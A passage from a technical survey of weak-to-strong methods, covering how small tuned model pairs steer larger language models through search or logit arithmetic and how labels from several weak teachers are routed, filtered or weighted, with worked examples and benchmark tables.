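Suppose the untuned model gives one of two answers, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The first earns a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. The formula gives the tuned model probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. The log-ratios of tuned to untuned probabilities are −0.82 and 1.18. They differ by 2, and multiplying that by β gives 1, the difference in reward.

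The argument also works in reverse. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that any tuned model is the exact solution for some reward, however it was trained. A developer can therefore derive a reward from any tuned model and its untuned version, although it may not be the reward the developer wants.

Since log-probabilities add up over tokens, the score is a sum too:

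score(y) = Σ [log π\*(token | text so far) − log π_ref(token | text so far)]

A typical reward model judges only a complete response. This score gives a running total after every token.

### Why a partial sum can guide a search

Zhou and colleagues show that, in theory, their running total is a good guide to how a response will turn out. Not every running total is. Counting captured pieces is a poor way to predict who will win a chess game, for example, because a player may sacrifice a piece to win. Apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt, β times Zhou and colleagues' total equals the final reward we should expect if the tuned model wrote the rest, minus the expected penalty for further drift. This holds because tuning makes an opening more likely to the extent that well-rewarded responses begin with it.

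In practice, the large model writes the rest of the text, so the method assumes that an opening that suits the small tuned model also suits the large one. Suppose a small model has been tuned to write positive film reviews. It may favour the opening "I expected to hate this film" because it always follows it with a pleasant surprise. An untuned large model might instead explain why it did hate the film. Frequent scoring limits this problem, since the next few words will show which way the review is going.

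### Chunk-level beam search

The search has three settings. The beam width W is the number of partial responses the search keeps, K is the number of continuations the large model samples for each, and L is the length of each continuation in tokens.

1. The search starts with W empty responses to the prompt.
2. The large model samples K continuations of L tokens for each one, which gives W × K candidates.
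3. The two small models score each candidate's whole text so far.
4. The search keeps the W candidates with the highest scores and drops the others.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until every response it has kept is complete, then returns the one with the highest score.

Suppose chunk A has a log-probability of −12 under the tuned model and −15 under the untuned one, while chunk B has −10 and −11. A scores 3 and B scores 1, so A wins. Tuning made A about 20 times as likely as before, and B less than three times as likely. B is still about seven times as likely as A under the tuned model, but its lead was even larger before tuning.

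The search would now discard B if the beam width were 1, but with a width of 2, B could still end up with the higher total. For example, if A's best continuation subtracts 1 from its total and B's adds 4, A's total becomes 2 and B's becomes 5.

Best-of-n is a special case in which W is 1, K is n and L has no limit, so the small pair chooses among complete responses. Shorter chunks let the search drop a bad response early and use its samples on a better one.

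Zhou and colleagues sample from the large model instead of considering every token in the vocabulary at each step. Sampling keeps the text close to what the large model would normally write, which replaces the explicit penalty for drifting. The search also needs only text from the large model, not its probabilities. If the models divide text into tokens differently, the small models process the text using their own vocabulary.

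### Adding the difference directly

Two earlier methods use the same difference in another way. Mitchell and colleagues call theirs emulated fine-tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, call theirs proxy-tuning. Both change the large model's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token:

new logit = large model's logit + α × (tuned small model's logit − untuned small model's logit)

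Suppose the large model is choosing between "So", with a logit of 3, and "Wait", with a logit of 1. It picks "Wait" 12% of the time. Suppose also that tuning raised the small model's logit for "Wait" from 1 to 4 and left "So" unchanged. With α at 1, this increase of 3 is added to the large model's logit for "Wait", which becomes 4, and the probability of "Wait" rises to 73%.

Proxy-tuning can therefore produce text that the large model would almost never write. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the small model had learned to put its final answer after four hash symbols. The steered models used this format in more than 99.7% of their responses, although they had never been trained on it. Search can only choose among continuations that the large model samples, and one with a 1% chance appears among 16 samples only about 15% of the time.

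When Liu and colleagues raised the steering strength α on TruthfulQA, answers became steadily more truthful, but they were most informative at α = 0.4, probably because stronger steering made the model decline to answer more often. Mitchell and colleagues mixed two differences, one from a model tuned to be helpful and one from a model tuned to be harmless, and could change the balance between them without retraining.

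Adding logits normally requires all three models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) loosens this requirement by combining models byte by byte, which let a pair of one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steer Llama 3.1 8B. The steered model consistently beat both the untuned Llama and the small tuned model. These methods still need the large model's probabilities, which *KnowProxy* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes as often inaccessible or unstable.

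### Sentiment and summaries

Zhou and colleagues first tested their search on two tasks, writing positive continuations of film reviews and summarizing Reddit posts. The guides were two versions of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. The "untuned" version had already been trained on example responses, so the two differed only in the later training on preferences. The guides steered two larger GPT-2 models as well as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

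A separate reward model, used in place of people, generated the preferences that tuned the small model and scored the final results on 1,000 test prompts. The search kept four partial responses and sampled four five-token continuations of each (W = 4, K = 4, L = 5). For a fair comparison, best-of-n chose from 16 responses. Emulated fine-tuning used the best of five strengths tried, while the search kept the same settings throughout.

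On summaries, the search clearly beat the other methods and nearly matched direct fine-tuning of the large models. On sentiment, emulated fine-tuning did better than the search where the vocabularies matched. Zhou and colleagues suggest that sentiment mostly requires changing single words, such as "hate" to "love", while a good summary requires changes to longer passages.

The best settings fit this explanation. With 16 candidates per step, sentiment improved most when the search kept one partial response, and summaries improved most when it kept eight. Very short chunks worked best for sentiment, and medium ones worked best for summaries.

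### AlpacaEval 2.0

The harder test was AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one of its own, and the benchmark adjusts the win rate because the judge tends to prefer longer answers. Zhou and colleagues used two existing pairs of 7B models as guides. On their own, the tuned Zephyr and Tulu models win 13.2% and 9.5% of comparisons, respectively. The table shows length-adjusted win rates in per cent.

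| Large model | Unguided | Best-of-n, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-n, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

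The 7B and 8B models used W = 4, K = 4 and chunks of 30 tokens. The 70B models used W = 2, K = 2 and the same chunk length. GPT-3.5 used W = 2, K = 2 and chunks of 100 tokens. Emulated fine-tuning was possible only for the two Llama 2 models, where it changed the win rate by about a point or less. Ordinary beam search using the large model's own probabilities had a similarly small effect, which shows that the gains come from the guides and not from the search itself.

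Llama-3-70B-Instruct gained 3.5 points when guided by Zephyr, which is about 28 more wins on 805 prompts. The standard error of a 36% win rate on that many prompts is at most 1.7 points, so this result would be only moderately convincing by itself. But the search beat both the unguided model and best-of-n in all ten comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, because they share prompts and guides, but chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

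Much of the gain comes from simple re-ranking. With Zephyr, best-of-n re-ranking accounts for 2.2 of the 3.5 points gained by Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 3.6 of the 4.1 points gained by GPT-3.5. Best-of-n does less well with Tulu.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct's gain was 6.3 points before the adjustment for length, so part of the raw improvement probably came from longer answers. Both guides also learned their preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, and a version of GPT-4 is the judge here. The experiment shows that small models can pass those preferences on to a much better model, but not that the answers became more accurate.

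A weak guide can be useful because its quality cancels out of the score. Tuning raised Tulu's length-adjusted win rate by only 0.4 points, from 9.0% to 9.5% after rounding, yet using the tuned and untuned pair to guide Llama-3-70B-Instruct raised that model's win rate by 4.7 points. Both Tulu models write much worse answers than the large model, but the difference between them still predicts which of the large model's answers GPT-4 will prefer.

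### What steering costs

Search replaces training with extra computation on every response. Adding up the parameters that process each token gives a rough estimate of this computation. When two 7B guides steer an 8B model, each sampled token passes through 22 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. With 16 candidates, the total is about 44 times the computation for one ordinary response. For a 70B model with four candidates, it is only about five times the computation for an ordinary 70B response.

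By this count, running Llama-3-70B-Instruct once takes about a fifth of the computation needed to steer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and it has a higher win rate (34.4%, compared with 27.2% for the steered 8B model). Search therefore makes most sense when the guides are much smaller than the large model and no better model is available. The delay grows less than the computation, because the large model can sample candidates in parallel and the guides can read a whole chunk at once.

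When the large model is accessed through a commercial interface, the developer must also resend the whole text for every chunk, because the interface doesn't keep its working memory between requests. Zhou and colleagues therefore used longer chunks for GPT-3.5.

Adding logits usually takes less compute, because each of the three models runs once per token. Mitchell and colleagues had the small tuned model draft several tokens, which the other two models checked in a single pass. This raised the speed of a 70B model with 7B guides from about 6 tokens per second to about 14 or 15, without changing the output.

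### Over-optimizing the small models' score

Zhou and colleagues warn that a more powerful search isn't always better, because it can over-optimize the score. The score only approximates what people want, and searching more candidates makes it more likely that one will score well by mistake. Suppose a garbled chunk has a log-probability of −80 under the tuned model and −86 under the untuned one. It scores 6 and beats chunk A, although both small models give it almost no probability. Such chunks are rare in samples from the large model, but drawing more samples makes it more likely that one will appear.

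Mitchell and colleagues worried about a similar problem in emulated fine-tuning, where a ratio of two tiny probabilities can promote a bad token. They tried a filter that leaves unlikely tokens unadjusted. The mildest version reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but the two stricter versions increased them to about 0.35.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) later tested chunk-level search in *W2S-AlignTree*, using the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions of Llama 3.2 1B to steer eight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two reward models scored the responses. Chunk-level search did worse than no guidance in 5 of the 16 comparisons. For Tulu 2 7B, it lowered the scores from both reward models, from −0.13 to −0.73 on one and from −6.48 to −8.04 on the other.

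The choice of pair may be one reason, because the difference between a pretrained model and an instruction-tuned one includes everything the model learned about answering questions, as well as which answers people prefer. Zhou and colleagues had left open whether a pretrained model could serve as the untuned half of the pair.

This also may not have been the same method. Ding and colleagues give a formula for the shared score that divides one log-probability by the other instead of subtracting, though this may be a misprint. In the earlier example, dividing would give A 0.80 and B 0.91, so B would win.

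Ding and colleagues' own method replaces beam search with Monte Carlo tree search, which can return to a neglected branch instead of discarding it. The method explores more widely where the large model is unsure what to write next. It beat the unguided model in all 16 comparisons and chunk-level search in 12. Chunk-level search was better for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, which were among the strongest models in the test.

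### Style, reasoning and knowledge

Although search can only choose among the large model's proposals, it can improve more than style, because choosing well at each step can produce responses that the model would rarely complete by itself. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes 3% of solutions correctly, and a set of four attempts contains a correct one about 12% of the time. If the search instead samples four versions of each step and the guide always recognises a correct one, 72% of solutions will be right. If the guide can't tell correct steps from wrong ones, the figure stays at 3%.

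The method's success therefore depends on whether the small models' score tracks correctness. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this, and leave tasks with known answers as an open question. Ding and colleagues' tasks also concern preferences. The best available evidence comes from methods that add logits, which are not limited to the large model's likely proposals.

Liu and colleagues steered Llama 2 70B with 7B models. This closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned and tuned 70B models across five tests of general instruction-following, but results varied widely between tasks. The first two rows below come from those tests, and the others show results with guides tuned for code, trivia or school mathematics.

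| Task | 7B guide alone | 70B untuned | 70B steered | 70B tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K, general chat guide | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Python functions | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Data-science code | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| Trivia | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| GSM8K, mathematics guide | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |

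On open-ended instructions, steering closed 97% of the gap, but the guide could already do most of the task alone. On GSM8K with the general guide, steering closed only 53%. On trivia, the steered model nearly matched direct tuning, probably because the large model already knew the answers and needed only to learn how to give them. The results were least encouraging on code, where steering barely improved on the small 7B code model on one benchmark and did worse on the other, so a developer would do better to run the small model alone.

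Mitchell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by combining models of different sizes. More pretraining mainly made responses more factual, and fine-tuning a larger model mainly made them more helpful. Guiding a large pretrained model with a small tuned one achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factuality that came from replacing a small tuned model with a large tuned one. However, GPT-4 graded the responses, and it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether a response contained an error. When the researchers checked 30 of the disagreements more closely, they sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

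Two studies from 2025 tested whether this kind of steering can transfer long reasoning. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) used a 1.5B reasoning model to guide Qwen2.5-32B, which had not been trained for long reasoning. (This is not the Zhang cited in the previous section.) The table shows the average percentage accuracy over eight attempts at each problem.

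| Benchmark | 1.5B guide alone | 32B alone | 32B steered | 32B fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| MATH, level 5 | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 |

On AIME 2025, steering more than doubled the large model's score, but only to 0.4 points above the guide's own score. The science and programming results are better evidence of weak-to-strong improvement, because there the guide was much worse than the model it improved. Forcing the large model to write for longer didn't produce the same benefit, so the guide did more than lengthen its answers. But the guide's supervision wasn't really weak, because it had been trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a far more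 capable model than either the guide or the large model.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the strength of the guidance. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that halving the strength lowered accuracy on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, from 62.2% to 36.6%, while raising it by half gave 41.9%. The unguided model scored 57.2%. A developer without correct answers to check against would have no way to notice these drops.

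Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, used guides trained by reinforcement learning and found a wider range of safe strengths, from about 0.3 to 1.5 on MATH problems. With a 14B guide, Qwen2.5-32B recovered on average 84.8% of the improvement from direct reinforcement learning, compared with 63.4% with a 7B guide. The 7B guide recovered 83.9% for a 14B model, so a wide capability gap may make the transfer less effective.

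This recovery rate leaves out the guide's own score, which makes the results look better than they are:

| Benchmark | 14B guide alone | 32B alone | 32B steered by 14B | 32B after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 78.2 | 68.6 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.4 | 3.3 | 18.3 | 27.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 42.9 | 33.1 | 43.5 | 44.9 |

On OlympiadBench, the steered model recovered 88% of the gap but beat its guide by only 0.6 points.

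To see what reinforcement learning had changed, Ouyang and colleagues also gave the untuned 32B model solutions written by its trained version. The untuned model's first choice for the next token matched the solution more than 95% of the time. The differences were mostly at words that begin a check or a new approach, such as "check" and "instead". This suggests that the small models transfer habits of reasoning, while the large model supplies most of the content. Liu and colleagues found something similar in arithmetic. Steering changed token probabilities more than twice as much on the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, as on the right.

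Steering can also pass on some facts. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model on news articles retrieved for a set of multiple-choice questions about recent events, which raised its accuracy on those questions from 28.4% to 37.2%. They then steered GPT-3.5 using the small model's versions from before and after this training, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. This gain is statistically significant, but only about a quarter as large as the small model's.

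*Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* reports that proxy-tuning can do worse than either the large model or the small one alone when their knowledge differs too much. Its remedy is to use a third model while tuning the small one, which improved accuracy by up to 5%.

### Testing the score before searching

Without running a search, a developer can test whether a pair of small models recognises correct answers. The large model answers a few hundred questions with known answers, 16 times each, and the small pair scores every response.

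The first thing to measure is how often at least one of the 16 answers is right. If the large model is right 50% of the time on a single attempt, re-ranking can raise accuracy by at most 2 percentage points when 52% of the questions have a correct answer among the 16, but by up to 30 points when 80% do.

The next check is how often the score ranks a correct answer above a wrong one to the same question. A rate near 50% means that the guides' score reflects something other than correctness, and a longer search would only find answers with more of that other quality. The developer should repeat the check on pairs of similar length, because the score is a sum over tokens and even a slight preference for each token can favour long answers.

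The developer can use the same samples to estimate how accurate best-of-16 would be. That accuracy can then be compared with the small tuned model's accuracy and with that of a majority vote among the 16, which needs no guides. Chunk-level search is worth trying only if best-of-16 beats both.

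## Assigning each example to a specialised weak teacher

Small-model search uses the same pair of guides for every prompt. A developer who has several weak models, each good at a different subject, might do better to assign each example to the model that is best at its subject. The difficulty is knowing which model to trust on each example. A classical mixture of experts learns this from correct labels, which a weak-to-strong developer doesn't have.

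### The classical mixture of experts

A mixture of experts consists of several expert models and a router. For an input x, the router gives each expert i a weight g_i(x), and the weights add up to 1. The combined prediction is a weighted average:

p(y|x) = Σ g_i(x) × p_i(y|x)

Training makes the correct label y more probable. One common procedure, expectation-maximization, alternates between two steps. It first works out how much credit each expert deserves for the correct label:

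credit_i = g_i(x) × p_i(y|x) / Σ_j g_j(x) × p_j(y|x)

It then moves the router's weights towards these credits and trains each expert mainly on the examples for which it earned credit.

Suppose the input is a photograph of a wolf, and the router starts by giving teachers A and B a weight of 0.5 each. A gives the label "wolf" a probability of 0.6 and B gives it 0.1. A's credit is 0.30/0.35, or 86%, so the router learns to rely on A for similar photographs.

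This calculation requires the correct label, "wolf". Without it, there is no credit to assign and nothing to train the router on. A vote or an average requires no labels, but Liu and Alahi point out that these work only when most of the teachers are right.

### Letting the student choose

Liu and Alahi's method, co-supervised learning, replaces the missing label with the student's current answer. It arranges the teachers in levels. One generalist is at the top, a few broad specialists are below it, and each further level has more specialists, with narrower expertise.

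1. The student trains on the generalist's labels, as in ordinary weak-to-strong training.
2. Every specialist at the next level labels every example.
3. For each example, the method picks the specialist that best fits the student's answer.
4. Two consistency filters discard labels that look unreliable.
5. The student trains on the remaining labels. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat with the next level of specialists.

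The rule in step 3 is:

chosen teacher = the z that maximizes p(z|x) × p(ŷ|x, z)

Here ŷ is the student's answer, and p(z|x) is the probability that the example belongs to teacher z's area. The product is the one in the credit formula, with ŷ in place of y. A separate classifier can estimate p(z|x), or the developer can treat all areas as equally likely.

If the student predicts "wolf" and the areas are equally likely, the rule picks A, because 0.6 is larger than 0.1. If a classifier instead gave B's area a probability of 0.9 and A's 0.1, the products would be 0.09 for B and 0.06 for A, and the rule would pick B.

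The student then trains on the chosen teacher's label, which may differ from the student's own answer. For example, the student answers "wolf" for three photographs. Teacher A specialises in wild animals and teacher B in pets.

| Animal | Teacher A | Teacher B | Chosen | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | wolf 0.6 | husky 0.8, wolf 0.1 | A | wolf |
| Coyote | coyote 0.7, wolf 0.2 | husky 0.5, wolf 0.1 | A | coyote |
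| Husky | wolf 0.6 | husky 0.8, wolf 0.1 | A | wolf |

The method is designed for cases like the coyote. The student gets the species wrong but is right that this is a wild animal, which is enough to select the teacher that gives the correct answer. With the husky, the student's mistake selects the only teacher that makes the same mistake. B is right and quite confident, but the rule uses only the probability B assigns to "wolf", so B's correct answer counts against it.

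The models' outputs for the wolf and the husky are identical. No rule based only on these outputs can choose correctly in both cases, so the method depends on the student being right, or nearly right, most of the time.

How often the method must choose the right specialist depends on how accurate the specialists are inside and outside their own areas. Suppose a generalist labels 60% of examples correctly, and specialists label 80% of examples correctly in their own area and 10% elsewhere. If the method finds the right specialist for a share q of the examples, its accuracy is 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q), which beats the generalist only when q is above about 71%. Narrower specialists increase both the possible gain in accuracy and the loss from a wrong assignment.

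### The two consistency filters

Some examples will be too hard for every teacher, so Liu and Alahi also try to remove bad labels, using agreement between several models. A common alternative is to discard the labels that disagree most with the student, but then the developer has to decide how many to discard, which depends on how many are wrong.

They split each round of training into two phases. In the first phase, they train a separate local student for each specialist, using only the examples assigned to it. In the second, a global student learns from all the areas together. A label has to pass two tests:

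- Teacher-student consistency: the local student's answer must be close to the specialist's label.
- Local-global consistency: the global student's answer must be close to the local student's.

In the experiments, "close" means top-3 agreement, which presumably requires one model's answer to be among the other's three most likely classes. If A labels a photograph "wolf" and its local student ranks coyote, wolf and fox highest, the label passes the first test. If the global student ranks three breeds of cat highest, the example fails the second test.

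The filters deliberately remove only the most suspicious labels in each round, to reduce the risk of discarding the hard questions the student most needs. Comparing the models' answers can reveal mistakes they make independently, but not ones they share. Neither filter would catch the husky's wrong label, because its teacher and the global student both classify it as a wolf, and the local student has learned from that teacher.

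Training the extra students also takes more compute. With levels of two, four and eight specialists, the method trains 14 local students and four global ones, including the first, while plain weak-to-strong training needs only one student. This takes little compute when each student is a single layer on top of a frozen model, but it would take much more if each were a fully fine-tuned language model.

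### Results on images

Liu and Alahi used simple classifiers on top of AlexNet as teachers and a simple classifier on top of DINOv2 as the student. DINOv2 is a much newer vision model than the DINO models in the 2023 experiments. Before trying specialists, Liu and Alahi weakened a single teacher step by step and found that PGR fell steadily as the capability gap widened.

The researchers divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, equally among two, four or eight specialists, so each specialist had 500, 250 or 125 classes. They trained the student on 40,000 images and tested it on another 10,000.

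With a perfect router, which always picks the right specialist, each doubling of the number of specialists raised the labels' accuracy by more than five percentage points, and the gains had not levelled off at eight. Assigning examples by the student's answers achieved about two thirds of this improvement. Going from one teacher to eight takes three doublings, so a perfect router would add at least 15 points and the student's choices roughly 10.

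The second dataset, DomainNet, has pictures of the same kinds of objects in six styles, including photographs, paintings and quick sketches. There were two specialists with three styles each, then six with one style each.

| Dataset | Most specialists | Gain in PGR, hard labels | Gain in PGR, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 8 | more than 15 | more than 15 |
| DomainNet | 6 | 17 | 14 |

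Hard labels name a single class, while soft labels keep the teacher's probability for each class. The gains are relative to plain training with one generalist teacher, averaged over three runs. Liu and Alahi report them as percentages, which most likely means percentage points of PGR. Removing doubtful labels helped in every setting, and on DomainNet it made going from two specialists to six especially worthwhile.

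These are large gains, but part of the ImageNet improvement comes from limiting each specialist to 125 of the 1,000 classes. A perfect router rules out the other 875 classes when it picks a specialist, so even a specialist that guesses at random would be right eight times as often as a teacher guessing among all 1,000. When the student does the routing, it supplies this information, so some of the knowledge the teachers seem to have is the student's own. DomainNet avoids this problem because knowing that a picture is a sketch doesn't reveal what it shows. The gain there was about as large, which is better evidence that specialists help.

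In both experiments the researchers knew the exact boundaries of each specialist's area, because they had created the areas from the class or style labels. Real specialists' areas overlap and leave gaps. The researchers also trained only the student's last layer, which limits how closely it can copy a bad label. A fully fine-tuned student could memorize a shared mistake in one round and use it to choose teachers in the next. Liu and Alahi say they don't know whether the results would carry over to language tasks or reward models.

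Another gap is the choice of baseline. The method trains the student partly on labels that match its own answers. The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues does the same with one teacher and almost no extra computation. A comparison with plain training therefore can't separate the gain due to the specialists from the gain due to reinforcing the student's existing answers.

### Combining teachers that cover the same ground

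Most work that uses several weak teachers on language tasks combines models that all attempt every question, so nobody has to choose between them. For example, the debate experiment by Lang and colleagues combines teachers that differ only in the transcript they read.

*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses boosting, which trains the teachers one after another. Each new teacher trains more heavily on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and more accurate teachers count for more in the combined answer. In the standard version, a teacher with an error rate of e gets a weight of ½ ln((1 − e)/e). A teacher that is wrong 20% of the time gets 0.69, one that is wrong 40% of the time gets 0.20, and one that guesses gets zero. *EnsemW2S* adapts this to language models by combining their probabilities for each token. The weak models train on easy questions with correct labels, then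 supervise a stronger model on hard ones. The paper reports average improvements of 5% on yes-or-no classification and 4% on written answers, with a maximum of 14%.

Boosting makes each teacher specialise in its predecessors' mistakes, but those mistakes needn't share a subject. It also gives each teacher a fixed weight for all questions, so a teacher that is excellent at chemistry and poor at everything else would get a low weight even on chemistry questions.

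*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used five different language models of about one billion parameters each to teach Qwen-7B on SciQ. The method treats the teachers' labels as a small sample of opinions. The student predicts a distribution over possible probabilities for each answer, rather than a single probability, so it can represent when the evidence on a question is thin. These results all use the auxiliary confidence loss, and the strong ceiling is 89.8%.

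| Teachers | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B alone | 84.1% | 0.71 |
| BLOOM-1B1 alone | 84.3% | 0.68 |
| Three, equal treatment of labels | 83.1% | 0.66 |
| Three, Bayesian | 85.0% | 0.76 |
| Five, equal treatment of labels | 85.3% | 0.75 |
| Five, Bayesian | 86.6% | 0.83 |

Simply pooling three teachers did worse than using the best one alone, because one of the three, Pythia-1.4B, was a poor teacher. The Bayesian version with five teachers beat the best single teacher by 2.3 points. This advantage depended on the confidence loss. Without it, the best single teacher and both versions with five teachers all produced students that scored about 83%.

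Cui and colleagues also tried a task in which the model writes out details from a spoken request, such as a restaurant's name. In one method, the weak teachers jointly picked a single answer for the student to learn from. The student's score fell from 70.3 to 67.1 when the number of teachers rose from three to five, possibly because one of the new teachers was bad at judging the candidate answers. Adding teachers can make the labels worse, even when they all work on the same task.

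*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* proposes RAVEN, a method that learns how to weight several weak models while the student trains. In tests on images, text and preferences, it outperformed the alternatives by more than 30% on data unlike the teachers' training data. It also gave higher weights to the more accurate teachers, even though they were not identified in advance. This is encouraging for routing because it suggests that a student can sometimes identify a better teacher.

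### Keeping the labels that several sources support

Another way to handle uneven teachers is to choose which labels to use. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained a process evaluator for biology, where checking each step of an argument requires an expert. A typical question is whether suppressing one gene in a certain type of human cell affects the activity of another.

Six automatic labellers marked every reasoning step as correct or incorrect. Three were the same 32B model with different prompts. The other three used the Math-Shepherd method with smaller models. They marked a step correct if at least half of a model's continuations from that step reached the right answer. A majority vote decided each step's label.

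Chan and colleagues then scored each label in two ways. The first score is one minus the variance of the six votes, so a unanimous label scores 1 and an even split scores 0.75. The second is the average of the first score over the 20 most similar steps in the dataset. Combining the two gives four groups:

| | Neighbours' labellers agree | Neighbours' labellers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers agree on this step | P1 | P2 |
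| Labellers disagree on this step | P3 | P4 |

P1 labels were the most useful on their own. P3 labels worked badly alone but often helped when added to P1, perhaps because a step that confuses the labellers is easier to learn when similar steps are clear. When the method picks whole arguments for training, it aims for equal shares of all four groups rather than keeping only the safest labels, so the evaluator also sees difficult material.

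The resulting evaluator chose the best of eight answers to questions about a type of cell it had not trained on. Trained on 100,000 arguments, it reached an F1 of about 64.5%, compared with 64.0% for the full set of 351,000. Training on all the arguments but only the P1 labels, about 62% of the total, gave roughly 64%. The reduction in data is more convincing than the half-point gain. When a different model wrote the answers, training on the full set gave 70.6%, compared with 68.4% and 69.7% for two versions of the smaller set.

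The second score, neighbourhood consensus, also measures less than its name suggests. It measures whether the labellers agreed with each other about the neighbouring steps, not whether those steps got the same label as the step being scored. A step unanimously marked correct among 20 steps unanimously marked incorrect would get a perfect score, although its label should be rechecked.

This isn't quite weak supervision in the sense of the 2023 experiments, because all six labellers had access to the correct final answer and the 32B judge was much larger than the 4B evaluator that learned from it. The experiment shows how to select from noisy labels for reasoning steps when final answers are known, but not that agreement would identify good labels when nobody knows the answer.

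### Learning when to trust a teacher

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) judge each label by the weak teacher's internal activity instead of by agreement. When the teacher finishes an answer, a small separate network uses the activity in the teacher's last layer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The student trains only on the answers with the highest estimates.

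The small network has to learn from questions with known answers, but these can come from a different source than the questions it later scores. For general knowledge, for example, it trained on MMLU and then scored answers to five other sets of multiple-choice questions. The table compares students trained on the same number of labels. The mathematics students were trained by reinforcement learning and the others by fine-tuning.

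| Task | Teacher → student | Teacher | Student untrained | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo 2, 1B → 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge | Qwen3, 0.6B → 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| AIME mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7B → 4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3, 0.6B → 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
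| Chess puzzles | OLMo 2, 1B → 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The trusted labels beat random weak labels in every row. In the first four rows, the student trained on them came close to or passed the one trained on correct labels, but in the last row it remained 13 points behind. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried keeping only the answers on which two weak teachers agreed. For the 13B OLMo student this gave 76.7%, better than random labels but well below the 80.9% from the trust scores.

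The student in the fourth row trained on different puzzles from the student trained on correct moves, so its higher score doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones. When the researchers kept the puzzles chosen by the trust scores but replaced the teacher's moves with the correct ones, the student reached 43.6%. The choice of puzzles therefore explains most of the lead over the 39.9% ceiling, and a fair ceiling would use the same puzzles. Some of the teacher's "wrong" moves were also at least as good as the official answer, according to a chess engine.

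Easier puzzles tended to get higher trust scores. Ease alone doesn't explain the gain, since the 14B student scored only 35.9% with randomly chosen puzzles of the same difficulty, compared with 38.1% with an ordinary random sample. Easy puzzles did help the 1.7B and 4B students.

A developer who has some correct labels for the target task can use them to decide how many weak labels to keep. For a given minimum trust score, suppose n labelled examples pass and a share r of them are wrong. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is at most:

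r + √(ln(20) / 2n)

If 1,000 examples pass and 5% are wrong, the limit on the error rate is 8.9%. If only 100 pass, the square-root term alone is 12%, so the developer couldn't guarantee an error rate below 10% even if every example were right. In one test with a 10% target, the rule kept 16.1% of the weak labels. The formula applies to a minimum score fixed in advance, so trying many minimum scores and picking the best weakens the guarantee.

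Trust scores carried over between question sets in the same format but got worse when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. They also need labelled data, unlike Liu and Alahi's assignment rule.

A developer could improve that rule with trust scores, by training one trust function for each specialist and sending every example to the specialist with the highest score. B might then score highly on the husky even though the student disagrees with B. The scores would have to be comparable between teachers, because a specialist whose trust function gave overly high scores would receive examples it couldn't label correctly. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave pipelines with several teachers to future work, so nobody has shown that this would work.

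### Choosing teachers by what the student inherits

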